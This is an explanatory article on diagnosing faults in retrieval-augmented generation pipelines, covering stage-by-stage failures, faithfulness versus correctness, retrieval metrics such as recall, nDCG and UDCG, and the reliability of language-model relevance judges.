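# Diagnosing retrieval-augmented generation: using recall, ranking quality and faithfulness together to find where answers go wrong

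## What a retrieval-augmented pipeline does and how it fails

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) pipeline answers a question by searching a collection of texts for relevant passages, placing the best of them in a language model's prompt, and having the model write its answer from them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), where they joined a language model to an index of Wikipedia. They distinguished the model's parametric memory, which it learned in training and stores in its weights, from the non-parametric memory of the index. An operator can update the index by adding a document, whereas changing the weights takes further training. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) list updating without retraining among the method's advantages,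 along with fewer invented facts and better answers on specialised subjects. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, work in much the same way, and Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, cite Google's figure of more than two billion users.

A wrong answer from a retrieval-augmented pipeline can come from a bad search, a good search whose best result never reached the model, or a model that misused the right passage. These faults need very different repairs, so a wrong diagnosis wastes time. Rewriting the model's instructions won't fix a bad search. Splitting and indexing the whole collection again when the model is at fault wastes even more time.

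### One question, stage by stage

*From Logs to Faults* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an employee asking a company chatbot, "How many days of parental leave are new employees entitled to?" It divides the pipeline behind the chatbot into five stages: rewriter, embedder, retriever, reranker and generator.

Before anyone asks a question, the operator cuts the documents into passages, often called chunks, which the pipeline then indexes and retrieves. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the documentation of a commercial search service, gives a default passage length of 800 tokens (words or pieces of words), with 400 tokens shared between one passage and the next. Passage length is a compromise, because very short passages become ambiguous, as Wu and colleagues point out, and long ones take more computation to process. A passage of any length loses its surroundings. For example,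 a line that gives a number of days is not much use if its heading, "New employees", ended up in another passage.

The **rewriter**, which many pipelines omit, turns the employee's wording into a better search query. For instance, OpenAI's service shortens "I'd like to know the height of the main office building" to "primary office building height". A rewriter fails when it changes the meaning of the question. It could turn "parental leave" into "maternity leave", for example, and the later stages would then use the wrong query even if they all worked correctly.

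Next the **embedder** converts the query into a vector, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. The passages already have vectors. OpenAI illustrates the benefit with the query "When did we go to the moon?" Vector similarity to the query is 65% for a sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 and 28% for one about eating a moon cake. Word overlap would rank them the other way, at 0% and 40%. Embedder faults tend to have simple causes, such as a missing or misspelled name in the text sent for conversion.

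The **retriever** compares the query's vector with the passages' vectors and returns the k closest passages, with k set by the operator. Some pipelines also run a keyword search, traditionally with BM25, a formula that gives more weight to rare words and corrects for text length. OpenAI's file-search tool does both. If the leave policy is not among the candidates, the retriever has failed.

A **reranker**, also optional, scores each candidate against the question, reorders the list and passes on the best few. In Naveed and colleagues' experiments, the rerankers received up to 64 candidates, and six passages went on to the generator. A reranker can therefore discard a passage that the retriever found. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) has a broader category for this, "packing failure", in which the evidence is missing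 from the context, the set of passages that goes into the prompt.

Finally, the **generator**, a language model, receives its instructions, the question and the context, and writes the answer. It still has its parametric knowledge when given a context, and may add claims that the context does not support. It may also abstain (decline to answer), which is correct only when the context lacks the answer.

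The parental-leave story is an example of a wrong abstention. The chatbot replies that the documents do not contain the information, although the logs show that the generator had received a passage of the leave policy that gave the number of days and did not use it. The engineer reasonably suspects the retriever, since a failed search would produce the same reply, but a better search would not have changed the answer.

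In the companion story, an employee asks what GDPR stands for, and the chatbot correctly answers that it is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. But the retriever had not returned the section that defines the term, so the generator answered from its training data. Because the answer is correct, the retriever's fault goes unnoticed until someone asks about an internal procedure that no model could have learned.

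Naveed and colleagues made up both examples to explain the problem, but deployed systems fail in similar ways. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a 2026 New York Times article, describes a failure much like the parental-leave case. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's AI Overview linked to the organisation's website, which lists him as a member, but answered that no record of his induction existed.

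### Correctness, faithfulness and factual precision

The GDPR answer was right and had no basis in the context, so a single notion of a "good answer" will not do. Three are in use:

- **Correctness** is agreement of the answer with a reference answer or with the facts.
- **Faithfulness** is the share of the answer's claims that the context supports, where a claim is one short statement extracted from the answer.
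- **Factual precision** is the share of the claims that some chosen knowledge source supports, such as an encyclopedia, whether or not the pipeline retrieved that source.

*Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) measures correctness and faithfulness in similar ways. It extracts statements from the answer, then compares them with the reference answer to get correctness and with the context to get faithfulness. Only the correctness check also counts statements in the reference answer that are missing from the pipeline's answer, so an answer can omit half of what the user needed and still be perfectly faithful.

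The invented cases below show how the three can differ. In each case, the question is "When did the Eiffel Tower open?" and the reference answer is 1889. Correctness concerns only the date, and factual precision is checked against an accurate encyclopedia.

| What the context contains | Answer | Correct? | Faithfulness | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passage about the tower's paint | It opened in 1889. | yes | 0 | 1 |
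| A leaflet with the misprint "1899" | It opened in 1899. | no | 1 | 0 |
| A passage about Tokyo Tower | Tokyo Tower opened in 1958. | no | 1 | 1 |
| The right date and nothing else | It opened in 1889. Painters recoat it about every seven years. | yes | 1/2 | 1 |
| The right date and nothing else | It opened in 1889. It stands in Lyon. | yes | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The paint passage shows the same failure as the GDPR case. With the leaflet, the generator worked correctly and the collection was at fault, which also happens in real systems. The Miami Herald recounts that the journalist Thomas Germain published a blog post about winning a fictitious hot-dog-eating championship. A day later, Google listed him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited the victory. The answer was presumably faithful to the post, even though the post was false.

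"Faithfulness" also has a second meaning, which causes confusion. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, reserve the word for citations that reflect where the model got its answer. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from its training and then attach a passage that agrees. Its output is identical to that of a model that relied on the passage. In their experiments, up to 57% of citations lacked this causal link. In the older, looser sense, faithfulness means that the passage supports the answer, which an evaluator can check from the texts alone. But a generator can score 1 in that sense without ever needing the retriever, at least on questions about well-known facts.

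An answer can be correct without being fully supported by the sources it cites. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) assessed 1,609 AI Overviews on short factual questions. About 91% contained the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their cited sources. This is a strict test, because one unsupported claim fails the whole overview; 67% of individual claims were supported. Oumi sells the technology behind the model that judged support, and Google objected that the benchmark contains errors and does not resemble real searches.

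Xu and colleagues found a much lower rate of unsupported claims in trending searches. Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support in the cited pages, with 4.1% conflicting with the pages and 7.0% not appearing in them. Different questions and judges probably explain some of the gap between 11% and 33%. The amount of source text might also contribute, since Oumi compared claims with the cited fragments of pages, while Xu and colleagues collected the full pages. Neither team could see the context that Google's model received, so both measured support by citations, which only approximates faithfulness. Xu and colleagues also found that source credibility and support for claims were largely independent, so better sources alone would not have fixed the unsupported claims.

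### How often a fault stays out of sight

Naveed and colleagues needed labelled runs to test RAGLog, a tool that finds faults from logs. They put 300 questions from three public datasets through five open-source pipelines, for a total of 1,500 runs. They could inspect each stage of these pipelines, which outside observers of Google cannot do with its system. Two language models judged every stage of every run using the reference answer and its evidence, and a third settled their disagreements.

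At least one stage was faulty in 551 runs (37%), but more than a third of those (202) still ended in a correct answer. The pipelines gave 357 wrong answers, and 252 of these (71%) involved a fault before the generator. The generator was still the stage most often at fault (329 runs), followed by the retriever (227).

These figures are less certain than they look. The paper describes the 252 wrong answers as caused by an earlier stage, but the labels show only that an earlier fault was present. No human checked the labels on these 1,500 runs. On a separate development set, the researchers reviewed 64 correct answers that the judges had marked down solely for unsupported statements, and they corrected 19 labels because some of the statements were harmless elaborations or common knowledge. Some of the 202 hidden faults are probably mislabelled in the same way. The labels probably also miss some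 faults, because the labelling rule counts a retriever as faulty only if none of its passages contains needed information, so a search that finds one of two required facts can pass. Even if a third of the hidden faults turned out not to be faults, more than one in ten correct answers would still come from a run with a faulty stage.

Faults that the researchers introduced on purpose showed the same pattern. When they misspelled the key name in the embedder's input, the answer was wrong in only three of 74 runs. When they removed the evidence from the retriever's results and the judges confirmed the fault, 49 of 50 answers were wrong. Checking only the answers would catch the missing evidence but miss nearly all the misspellings.

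End-to-end accuracy, the share of questions a pipeline answers correctly, therefore cannot locate a fault and does not always reveal one. The parental-leave failure and a failed search both score zero, while the GDPR answer scores one despite the fault behind it.

### The earliest fault and the bottleneck

Locating the fault in each run does not settle what to repair. The earliest fault in a run is the first stage, in order of execution, that introduces an error. The bottleneck of a system is the component whose improvement would raise answer quality most. The most common earliest fault may not be the bottleneck, so the 71% does not by itself show that the stages before the generator should be repaired first.

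The component with the most earliest faults is not necessarily the bottleneck. For example, a pipeline might give 100 wrong answers, 60 with their earliest fault in the retriever and 40 with a fault only in the generator. If the generator would also have mishandled 50 of the 60 when given the right passages, a perfect retriever would fix only 10 answers. A perfect generator would fix 40, so the generator is the bottleneck.

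The problem is older than RAG. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied an image-captioning system in which a detector listed words for the things in a picture, a language model built captions from the words, and a reranker picked the best caption. Paid workers corrected each component's output, and the rest of the system then ran on the corrected version. Correcting the detector's output improved the system by 18%, correcting the language model's by 3%, and correcting the reranker's by 27%. The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker.

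Some corrections made the captions worse. For a picture of a teddy bear with glasses, the detector had wrongly listed "computer". When the word list was corrected, the language model assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses and produced a caption about a person instead. Later components can come to depend on the errors of earlier ones, and RAG pipelines could have the same problem.

A claim about a bottleneck also applies only to a particular system and set of questions. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) make such a claim in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* for MultiHop-RAG, a benchmark of questions whose answers combine two to four facts from news articles. Their retriever found at least one relevant passage far more reliably than it found all the necessary ones, and at realistic values of k the missing passages limited the answers more than the generator did. Their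 evidence is a pilot of 50 questions, and the result could easily differ for single-fact questions.

The order of work follows from these distinctions:

1. **Label** which passages help to answer each test question. Without labels nobody can tell a failed search from a question that the collection cannot answer.
2. **Score retrieval** against the labels, both on the retriever's candidates and on the context, so that losses at the reranker show up.
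3. **Score support**, claim by claim, and keep it apart from correctness.
4. **Combine** the results question by question. Two averages cannot reveal whether the failed searches and the wrong answers fall on the same questions.
5. **Test by substitution.** The combined results only name a suspect. Supplying known good passages, or another generator, shows whether the answers improve.
6. **Report** the scores with their uncertainty, and with the questions and settings to which they apply.

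## Labelling the evidence and scoring retrieval

A retrieval score compares the passages a pipeline found with those it should have found. Before scoring, somebody has to choose the test questions and decide which passages help answer them. Gaps in this work can distort every later number. Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *Completing Missing Annotation* that seven widely used test sets lacked labels for most of their relevant passages.

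### Collecting the questions

The best questions come from a system's users, because developers rarely think of everything users will ask or how they will phrase it. Thakur, Lin and colleagues (2025) built *FreshStack* from questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other. They chose five recent programming topics, kept the questions with an accepted answer, and used public code and documentation as the collection to search. GPT-4o then split each question and answer into nuggets, each a single piece of information that a complete answer should contain. The finished test sets contain 672 questions with about three nuggets each.

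A new system has no users, so its developers often have a language model write the questions. The simplest method is to show the model a passage and ask for a question that the passage answers. That passage becomes the question's label, so no separate labelling is needed, but the question tends to repeat the passage's wording, which makes the search too easy. Other passages that answer the same question also stay unlabelled.

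The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, started from search queries instead. The organisers automatically turned clusters of related queries into longer requests, as Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) describe in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*. For example, "Are professional athletes overpaid?" and related queries became a two-sentence request about sport's effects on society. Language models then split each request into parts, and people reviewed and corrected the result.

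A test set also needs questions that the collection cannot answer, to show whether the pipeline abstains. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) used GPT-4o to write some, giving it typical questions and asking for off-topic ones. These are probably too easy, since a chatbot for employees can recognise that a question about volcanoes is off-topic. Employees are more likely to ask about something the documents almost cover, such as leave for foster parents when the policy mentions only birth and adoption. An operator can create such cases by deleting the relevant passages from a copy of the index.

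Labelling also turns up real questions without full supporting evidence. Thakur and colleagues found no supporting passage for 11.8% of their questions, and at least one unsupported nugget in a further 34.2%. They removed both groups, which suits a benchmark for comparing retrievers. An operator who did the same would discard nearly half of the real questions, including those where the pipeline should abstain or give a partial answer. It is better to keep these questions as a separate group, and to treat "no evidence found" as provisional, because a better search may still find some.

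Finally, the operator needs a log of each test run containing the retriever's candidates in order, the reranked list, and the exact text that entered the prompt. The prompt can differ from the reranked list if, for example, a length limit cuts off the last passage. In the parental-leave case, only the logged prompt showed that the generator had received the policy.

### Documents, passages, spans and nuggets

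Suppose the leave policy is part of an 80-page staff handbook. The easiest way to label the evidence is to mark the whole document as relevant, but then a retriever that returns the handbook's page on parking gets credit for a successful search.

Labelling the **passage** that states the number of days avoids this. But these labels become useless when the operator changes the passage length, which is one of the settings operators most want to compare, because the old passages no longer exist.

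A label on a **text span** remains valid after the change. The labeller marks the position in the document of the sentence that gives the number of days, and any passage containing that sentence counts as relevant. The operator needs a rule for passages that contain only half of it. A span also marks only one place, but the same information may appear elsewhere, such as in a list of frequently asked questions.

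**Nugget** labelling starts with a piece of information and records every passage that contains it. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes a TREC evaluation of report writing in which assessors write nuggets as question-and-answer pairs. A pair for the leave policy might be "How many days do new employees get?" and "20". This method takes a lot of work because every candidate passage must be checked against every nugget. For their benchmark *CoverageBench*, Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) had a language model make 686,576 such checks on the same RAGTIME data, and fewer than 6% were positive.

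Labels can also be graded. The TREC assessors used a scale from 0 to 4. A passage about the right subject that answers no part of the request gets 1, a passage that answers one part gets 2, and one that answers four or more parts gets 4. The grade does not show which parts a passage answers, so two passages graded 3 may contain the same information. For diagnosis, a passage graded 1 should count as irrelevant, and it could even be a distractor, which looks related but misleads the generator.

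For a pipeline that is still changing, spans are probably the best choice for single-fact questions and nuggets for everything else.

### Recall, reciprocal rank and nDCG

For example, a collection might contain three passages relevant to a question. The retriever returns five results, including two of these passages at ranks 2 and 5.

**Recall@k** is the share of a question's relevant passages that appear among the first k results:

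Recall@k = (relevant passages in the first k) / (all relevant passages)

Here, Recall@5 is 2/3, or 0.67.

**Hit rate@k** is the share of questions with at least one relevant passage among the first k results. Each question scores 1 or 0, and this one scores 1. Authors often call this recall. *RAGalyst* (2025), an evaluation framework, treats the two terms as synonyms, and *Comparative Analysis of Neural Retriever-Reranker Pipelines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation over Knowledge Graphs* (2026) defines Recall@k as the probability of retrieving at least one relevant document. The two measures are equal when each question has exactly one relevant passage, which may explain the confusion. Otherwise the hit rate is usually higher and never lower. For example, a pipeline that always finds only one of two necessary facts has a hit rate of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Anyone comparing published "recall"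 figures should therefore check the formula first.

**Reciprocal rank** is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result, so it is 1/2 here. Its average over a set of questions Q is the **mean reciprocal rank**, or MRR:

MRR = (1/|Q|) × (sum over all questions of 1/rank of the first relevant result)

Papers differ in how they score a search that finds no relevant result in the top k. *FRESCO* (2026), a benchmark for rerankers, gives it 0. *LegalMALR* (2026), a study of search in Chinese statutes, treats the first relevant result as if it came just after the cut-off, so the search scores 1/11 when k = 10. MRR counts only the first relevant result, so it is a poor fit for questions that need several passages.

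**Normalised discounted cumulative gain**, or nDCG, takes account of every relevant result and its position. Each result has a gain g, which is 1 for a relevant passage and 0 for an irrelevant one. Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) adds up the gains after dividing each by a number that grows with the rank:

DCG@k = g₁/log₂(2) + g₂/log₂(3) + … + gₖ/log₂(k + 1)

nDCG@k = DCG@k / IDCG@k

IDCG@k is the DCG of the best possible list. In the example, DCG@5 is 1/log₂(3) + 1/log₂(6) = 0.631 + 0.387 = 1.018. The best list would have the three relevant passages at ranks 1, 2 and 3, for an IDCG@5 of 1 + 0.631 + 0.5 = 2.131. nDCG@5 is therefore 0.48.

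Now suppose that a reranker moves the same two passages to the top:

| Ranks of the relevant results | Recall@5 | Hit rate@5 | Reciprocal rank | nDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

Recall does not change, because the same passages are present. nDCG improves but stays below 1, because the third relevant passage is missing. Some programs build the best possible list only from passages that the retriever returned. They would give the second row an nDCG of 1.00, which would hide the missing passage. That calculation is reasonable for testing a reranker alone, since a reranker cannot recover a passage it never received.

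Graded labels also require a choice of gain formula for nDCG. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, uses the grade itself as the gain, while *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2026) uses 2 to the power of the grade, minus 1. Suppose only two passages are relevant, with grades 1 and 2, and the retriever ranks the weaker one first and the stronger one second. nDCG is 0.86 with the first formula and 0.80 with the second. The two formulas give the same score when labels are yes-or-no.

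Unanswerable questions do not belong in any of these averages. Their recall is undefined, because computing it would mean dividing by zero, and *FRESCO* sets nDCG to 0 when no relevant passage exists. If a fifth of the questions were unanswerable, a perfect retriever would average an nDCG of only 0.8.

### The candidate pool and the prompt

The most informative k is the number of passages that a stage passes on. Naveed and colleagues' rerankers cut 64 candidates to six, so Recall@64 and Recall@6 would be the natural choices. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports Recall@100, nDCG@10 and MRR. It omits mean average precision, another common ranking score, which tracked nDCG@10 almost exactly across 167 configurations, so reporting both would add little.

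In a pipeline where the retriever returns 100 candidates and the reranker puts five of them in the prompt, recall@100 on the candidates measures the retriever alone, and recall@5 on the prompt measures the retriever and reranker together. The difference is the recall lost to the reranker and the cut-off.

Suppose there are 200 questions with one relevant passage each. The passage is among the candidates for 180 questions (a recall of 0.90) and in the prompt for 130 (0.65). The retriever missed 20 passages, and the reranker and cut-off removed another 50. The engineer can look for those 50 further down the reranked list. If 40 of them are at ranks 6 to 10, a prompt with ten passages would include them, but the generator would have more text to process. If most are around rank 60, the reranker is scoring them too low, and a slightly longer prompt won't help.

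Recall of the full pool cannot show whether a reranker works. The TREC organisers submitted one run that merged two retrievers' results and another that also used a reranker. Both had a Recall@100 of 0.227, as expected if the reranker only reordered the same 100 passages, but nDCG@30 rose from 0.60 to 0.65 with reranking. Thakur and colleagues, however, saw no improvement from reranking on two of their five topics. To see what a reranker contributes, an engineer can compare Recall@5 before and after reranking.

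Low recall does not always mean that retrieval failed. The TREC run with the highest nDCG@30, 0.69, had a Recall@100 of 0.23, probably because broad requests have hundreds of relevant passages. If 400 passages were relevant, 100 results that were all relevant would reach a recall of only 0.25. A prompt of five passages cannot exceed a recall of 0.5 when ten are relevant. The measured recall should therefore be reported with the highest possible value. For questions with many relevant passages, counting facts makes more sense than counting passages.

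### Questions that need several facts

If four passages all state the number of days of leave, the generator needs only one of them. Samuel and colleagues point out in *CoverageBench* that finding every relevant passage is enough to cover all the facts, but is not necessary.

**Subtopic recall@k** is the share of a question's nuggets that appear anywhere in the first k results. The order of those results and repeated nuggets don't affect the score. Toolkits such as RAGChecker compute a similar measure, claim recall, from the statements in a reference answer.

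**Alpha-nDCG@k** also accounts for order and gives less credit for repetition. A passage scores (1 − α)ᵐ for each nugget it contains, where m is the number of earlier results with the same nugget. With α at 0.5, a common choice, the first passage with a nugget scores 1, the second 0.5 and the third 0.25. The rest of the calculation is the same as for nDCG.

Suppose a full answer about parental leave needs three nuggets: the number of days, the waiting period and how to apply. Four passages in the collection give the number of days, one gives the waiting period and one explains how to apply. The table compares three possible lists of four results.

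| Results in order | nDCG@4 | Subtopic recall@4 | Alpha-nDCG@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| days, irrelevant, waiting period, irrelevant | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| days, days, waiting period, days | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| days, waiting period, how to apply, irrelevant | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The second list replaces the first list's irrelevant results with repetitions. This raises nDCG to a perfect 1.00, although the generator still cannot explain how to apply. The third list contains everything the generator needs but has a lower nDCG. Alpha-nDCG scores the third list highest, but repetitions still raise the score somewhat, so subtopic recall shows more clearly whether a list contains the necessary facts.

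Real rerankers can make this kind of exchange. On 19 report requests in *CoverageBench*, a reranker called Rank1 left a strong retriever's nDCG@20 almost unchanged (0.819 before, 0.821 after) but lowered its subtopic recall from 0.836 to 0.786. Samuel and colleagues suggest that the reranker concentrated on some aspects of the requests and neglected others. This result is an exception, since Rank1 raised the same retriever's subtopic recall on the benchmark's six other datasets.

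FreshStack shows that a search can find most of the facts while missing many of the relevant passages. On its questions about LangChain, a toolkit for building language-model applications, one combination of four retrievers found 71% of the nuggets in its first 20 results, but only 48% of the relevant passages in its first 50. Passage recall alone would make the search look much worse than it was.

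Subtopic recall gives a minor detail as much weight as the main point unless the labels separate them, as TREC's do by marking each nugget "vital" or "okay". Average subtopic recall can also mislead when questions need every fact. If an answer depends on comparing two dates, finding only one gives a subtopic recall of 0.5 but is little help in answering the question. For such questions, the share for which all nuggets were found is more useful. An operator should also measure ordinary relevance. *Decompose, Estimate, Select* (2026), which proposes a method for choosing varied passages, reports nDCG@10 beside its coverage scores to check that the variety does not come from irrelevant material.

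### Relevant passages without labels

All these scores are calculated as if the labels were complete, but they rarely are, because nobody can read millions of passages for every question. Benchmark organisers usually run several retrievers, merge their top results into a pool and have people label only that pool. Scoring programs then count every other passage as irrelevant, which penalises any retriever that finds relevant passages outside the pool.

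*BEIR* (2021), a widely used collection of retrieval benchmarks, gives an example from a COVID-19 dataset. ANCE, a retriever that compares vectors, had an nDCG@10 of 0.654, slightly below the keyword formula BM25, but 14.4% of its top-ten results had no label. After annotators labelled the missing results for all the systems, ANCE scored 0.735, well ahead of BM25. For another BEIR dataset, of arguments on controversial subjects, *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval* (2024) reports that more than 78% of the unlabelled top results were relevant when judged.

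*Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval* (2020), which introduced ANCE, recommends tracking the "hole rate", the share of top results without labels. A retriever with a high hole rate may be good or bad, but it differs from those used to build the pool, and its measured recall is not very informative.

In the largest of these repairs, Ban and colleagues collected the top ten results of 25 retrievers for 3,657 questions, removed the obviously irrelevant ones and labelled the rest, mostly with language models. They found 29,824 relevant passages beyond the 6,976 in the original labels, which raised the average from about two per question to ten. BM25's hit rate@10 rose from 0.42 to 0.65, and 20 of the 25 retrievers changed rank.

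Missing labels can make measured recall too high or too low. Suppose ten passages are relevant but only one is labelled. If a retriever returns the labelled passage and two of the other relevant ones, its measured recall is 1. If it returns three of the unlabelled relevant passages instead, its measured recall is 0. Its true recall is 0.3 in both cases.

A falsely low score is especially harmful for diagnosis. The pipeline may answer correctly from an unlabelled passage, which the labels count as a failed search. The engineer then concludes that the generator used its parametric knowledge, as in the GDPR example, when nothing was wrong. Ban and colleagues found that the search and the answer either both succeeded or both failed on 70% of questions with the original labels, and on 84% with the new ones.

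An operator can avoid many of these gaps by building the pool with both keyword and vector searches, and by searching with the reference answer and the nuggets as well as the question, as Thakur and colleagues did. When the operator later tests a new retriever, its unlabelled top results need labels before its scores can be meaningfully compared with those of other retrievers.

### Language models as relevance judges

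Labelling on this scale by hand is too expensive for most operators, so they use a language model, called an LLM judge, to label the passages. These judges rank systems well but are much less reliable on single passages.

Automatic labels seem to rank retrieval systems much as human labels do. In *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation*, Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin (2024) deleted labels from three TREC datasets until only 10% remained and had language models fill the gaps. They compared the resulting system rankings with those from the full labels using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, reached 0.92. At TREC 2025, human and automatic labels also ranked the submitted systems similarly, although their scores for individual requests varied more.

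With automatic labels, recall may be harder to reproduce than nDCG. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which such labels preserved the ranking of systems by nDCG and MRR, but not by Recall@10.

Agreement on individual labels is much weaker. Researchers often measure it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. *TRUE* (2025), which presents a framework for automatic labelling, reports values of roughly 0.20 to 0.45, with better agreement when neighbouring grades were merged. TREC 2025 invited teams to submit relevance labels, and the best entries reached an agreement of only 0.30 to 0.34 with the human assessors.

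LLM judges mostly err by grading passages too high. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested four small open models on TREC passages with human grades. The models graded 45% to 67% of passages too high and only 5% to 12% too low. Larger models might do better, but size alone doesn't fix the problem. When Ban and colleagues used a single Llama model with 70 billion parameters as the judge, it accepted half of the irrelevant passages.

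Rankings of systems can stay correct despite this because a lenient judge raises every system's score. But when a single pipeline is being diagnosed, a judge that accepts an irrelevant passage makes a failed search look successful, and the wrong answer is then blamed on the generator.

The judges also gave lower grades to passages after Yu and colleagues had a model shorten them without changing their meaning. An operator who uses an LLM judge to compare passages of 200 and 800 tokens may therefore favour the longer ones only because of their length.

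One common remedy is to send the doubtful cases to people, and *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) proposes doing so when the model's confidence is low. But Yu and colleagues found that their models were almost as confident when wrong as when right, and sometimes more so. Disagreement between models seems to be a better signal. Ban and colleagues gave two copies of a model the reference answer and opposite starting positions, let them argue for up to two rounds, and passed the unresolved cases to people. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on relevant passages and on irrelevant ones, using 700 expert-labelled pairs:

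| Method | Share of cases sent to people | Balanced accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0% | 73.9% |
| Low confidence | 3.5% | 82.1% |
| Low confidence | 50% | 96.3% |
| Disagreement after debate | 3.5% | 95.2% |

Even 95.2% leaves many errors when most candidates are irrelevant. The debating models wrongly accepted about 8% of the irrelevant passages. If that rate held for all 116,622 pairs that Ban and colleagues labelled, roughly 7,600 of the 29,824 passages they newly labelled relevant, or a quarter, would be irrelevant. The remaining additions would still outnumber the original labels three to one, so the conclusion that the benchmarks had large gaps holds, but the exact recall of any one retriever is less certain.

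Nugget labels have similar errors. Samuel and colleagues compared the automatic nugget labels for one *CoverageBench* dataset with TREC's human relevance labels. The model found a nugget in 90% of the documents that TREC's assessors had judged relevant, but 31% of the documents in which it found one had been judged irrelevant. In a companion paper, *Beyond Relevance*, Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) attribute the disagreement to the assessors' broader definition of relevance, since a document could be relevant without containing any nugget. But that would mainly explain the relevant documents in which the model found no nugget. The 31% seems better explained by the model crediting documents with nuggets too readily.

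An operator who relies on automatic labels should therefore have a person check separate random samples of the accepted and rejected passages. The two error rates show whether the judge model is making failed searches look successful or successful ones look failed. The judge should also be a different model from the reranker, because a model that shares the reranker's mistakes will accept the irrelevant passages that the reranker ranks highly.

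## How well retrieval scores predict answer quality

Improving a retrieval score is only worthwhile if the answers improve too. Researchers designed MRR and nDCG for people reading a page of search results. Both scores rest on the assumptions that people start at the top and pay less attention to each result further down, and that they can easily skip irrelevant results. A relevant result therefore counts for less at a lower rank, and an irrelevant result counts as zero, with no penalty.

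A language model receives all its passages in one prompt, so neither assumption clearly applies. Papers still assume the first one holds. For example, *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* justifies using MRR on the ground that ranking the correct passage first instead of fifth greatly improves the generator's output.

### Irrelevant passages do harm

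Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, tested whether irrelevant passages are harmless. They gave a generator one irrelevant passage at a time and told it to answer only from that passage or abstain. They define a passage's distracting effect as the probability that the generator answers instead of abstaining. For the parental-leave question, a passage about days of sick leave would probably have a higher distracting effect than a passage about parking, which would probably have a low one.

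Six models then answered questions using one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones. With weak distractors (an effect below 0.2), they answered 81% to 90% of the questions correctly. With strong distractors (above 0.8), they answered 76% to 84% correctly. Each model lost between 5 and 9 percentage points, although recall, MRR and nDCG are the same in both conditions. Size gave little protection, since the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, lost 7 points.

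Strong distractors are common because retrievers select text that resembles the question, and distractors resemble it too. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) found at least one highly distracting passage in the top ten results for more than 60% of queries.

The number of distractors also seems to matter. In *NanoKnow* (2026), the accuracy of a small model called nanochat fell from 0.447 with one distractor to 0.378 with four. The passage with the answer was at the far end of the prompt from the question, so each added distractor also put more text between them, which may explain some of the drop.

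### Position matters less than expected

Trappolini and colleagues also varied the position of a single relevant passage among irrelevant ones. Their test model, Qwen 7B, answered most accurately when the passage was at either end of the context and least accurately when it was in the middle, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". nDCG and MRR fall steadily as the passage moves from first to last, so they are lowest for the last position, even though the model answers well when the passage is there.

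This effect of position nearly disappears with real search results. Cuconasu and colleagues found that arranging passages to suit a model's preferred positions worked no better than shuffling them. They attribute this to retrievers ranking both relevant and distracting passages near the top, so a favourable position gives the distracting passages more influence too.

Rank still matters because it determines which passages enter the prompt. If the prompt includes the top five, moving the leave policy from rank 8 to rank 4 could change the answer. Moving it from rank 4 to rank 1 probably won't, although that raises MRR far more.

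### A score that counts distraction

Trappolini and colleagues used these findings to design a new score, Utility and Distraction-aware Cumulative Gain (**UDCG**). Each passage has a utility, which is the probability that the generator answers when it receives only that passage. The utility has a plus sign if the passage is relevant and a minus sign if it is irrelevant. For a context of k passages:

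UDCG = σ((sum of positive utilities)/k + γ × (sum of negative utilities)/k)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps the result between 0 and 1. The researchers set γ to 1/3, so a distractor subtracts a third as much as an equally persuasive relevant passage adds.

Suppose that a context has one relevant passage with a utility of 0.9 and four irrelevant ones. UDCG is 0.54 if each irrelevant passage has a utility of −0.1, and 0.49 if each has a utility of −0.9. The difference looks small because, with γ at 1/3, the score ranges only from 0.42 to 0.73. The score is useful for comparing contexts but means little on its own.

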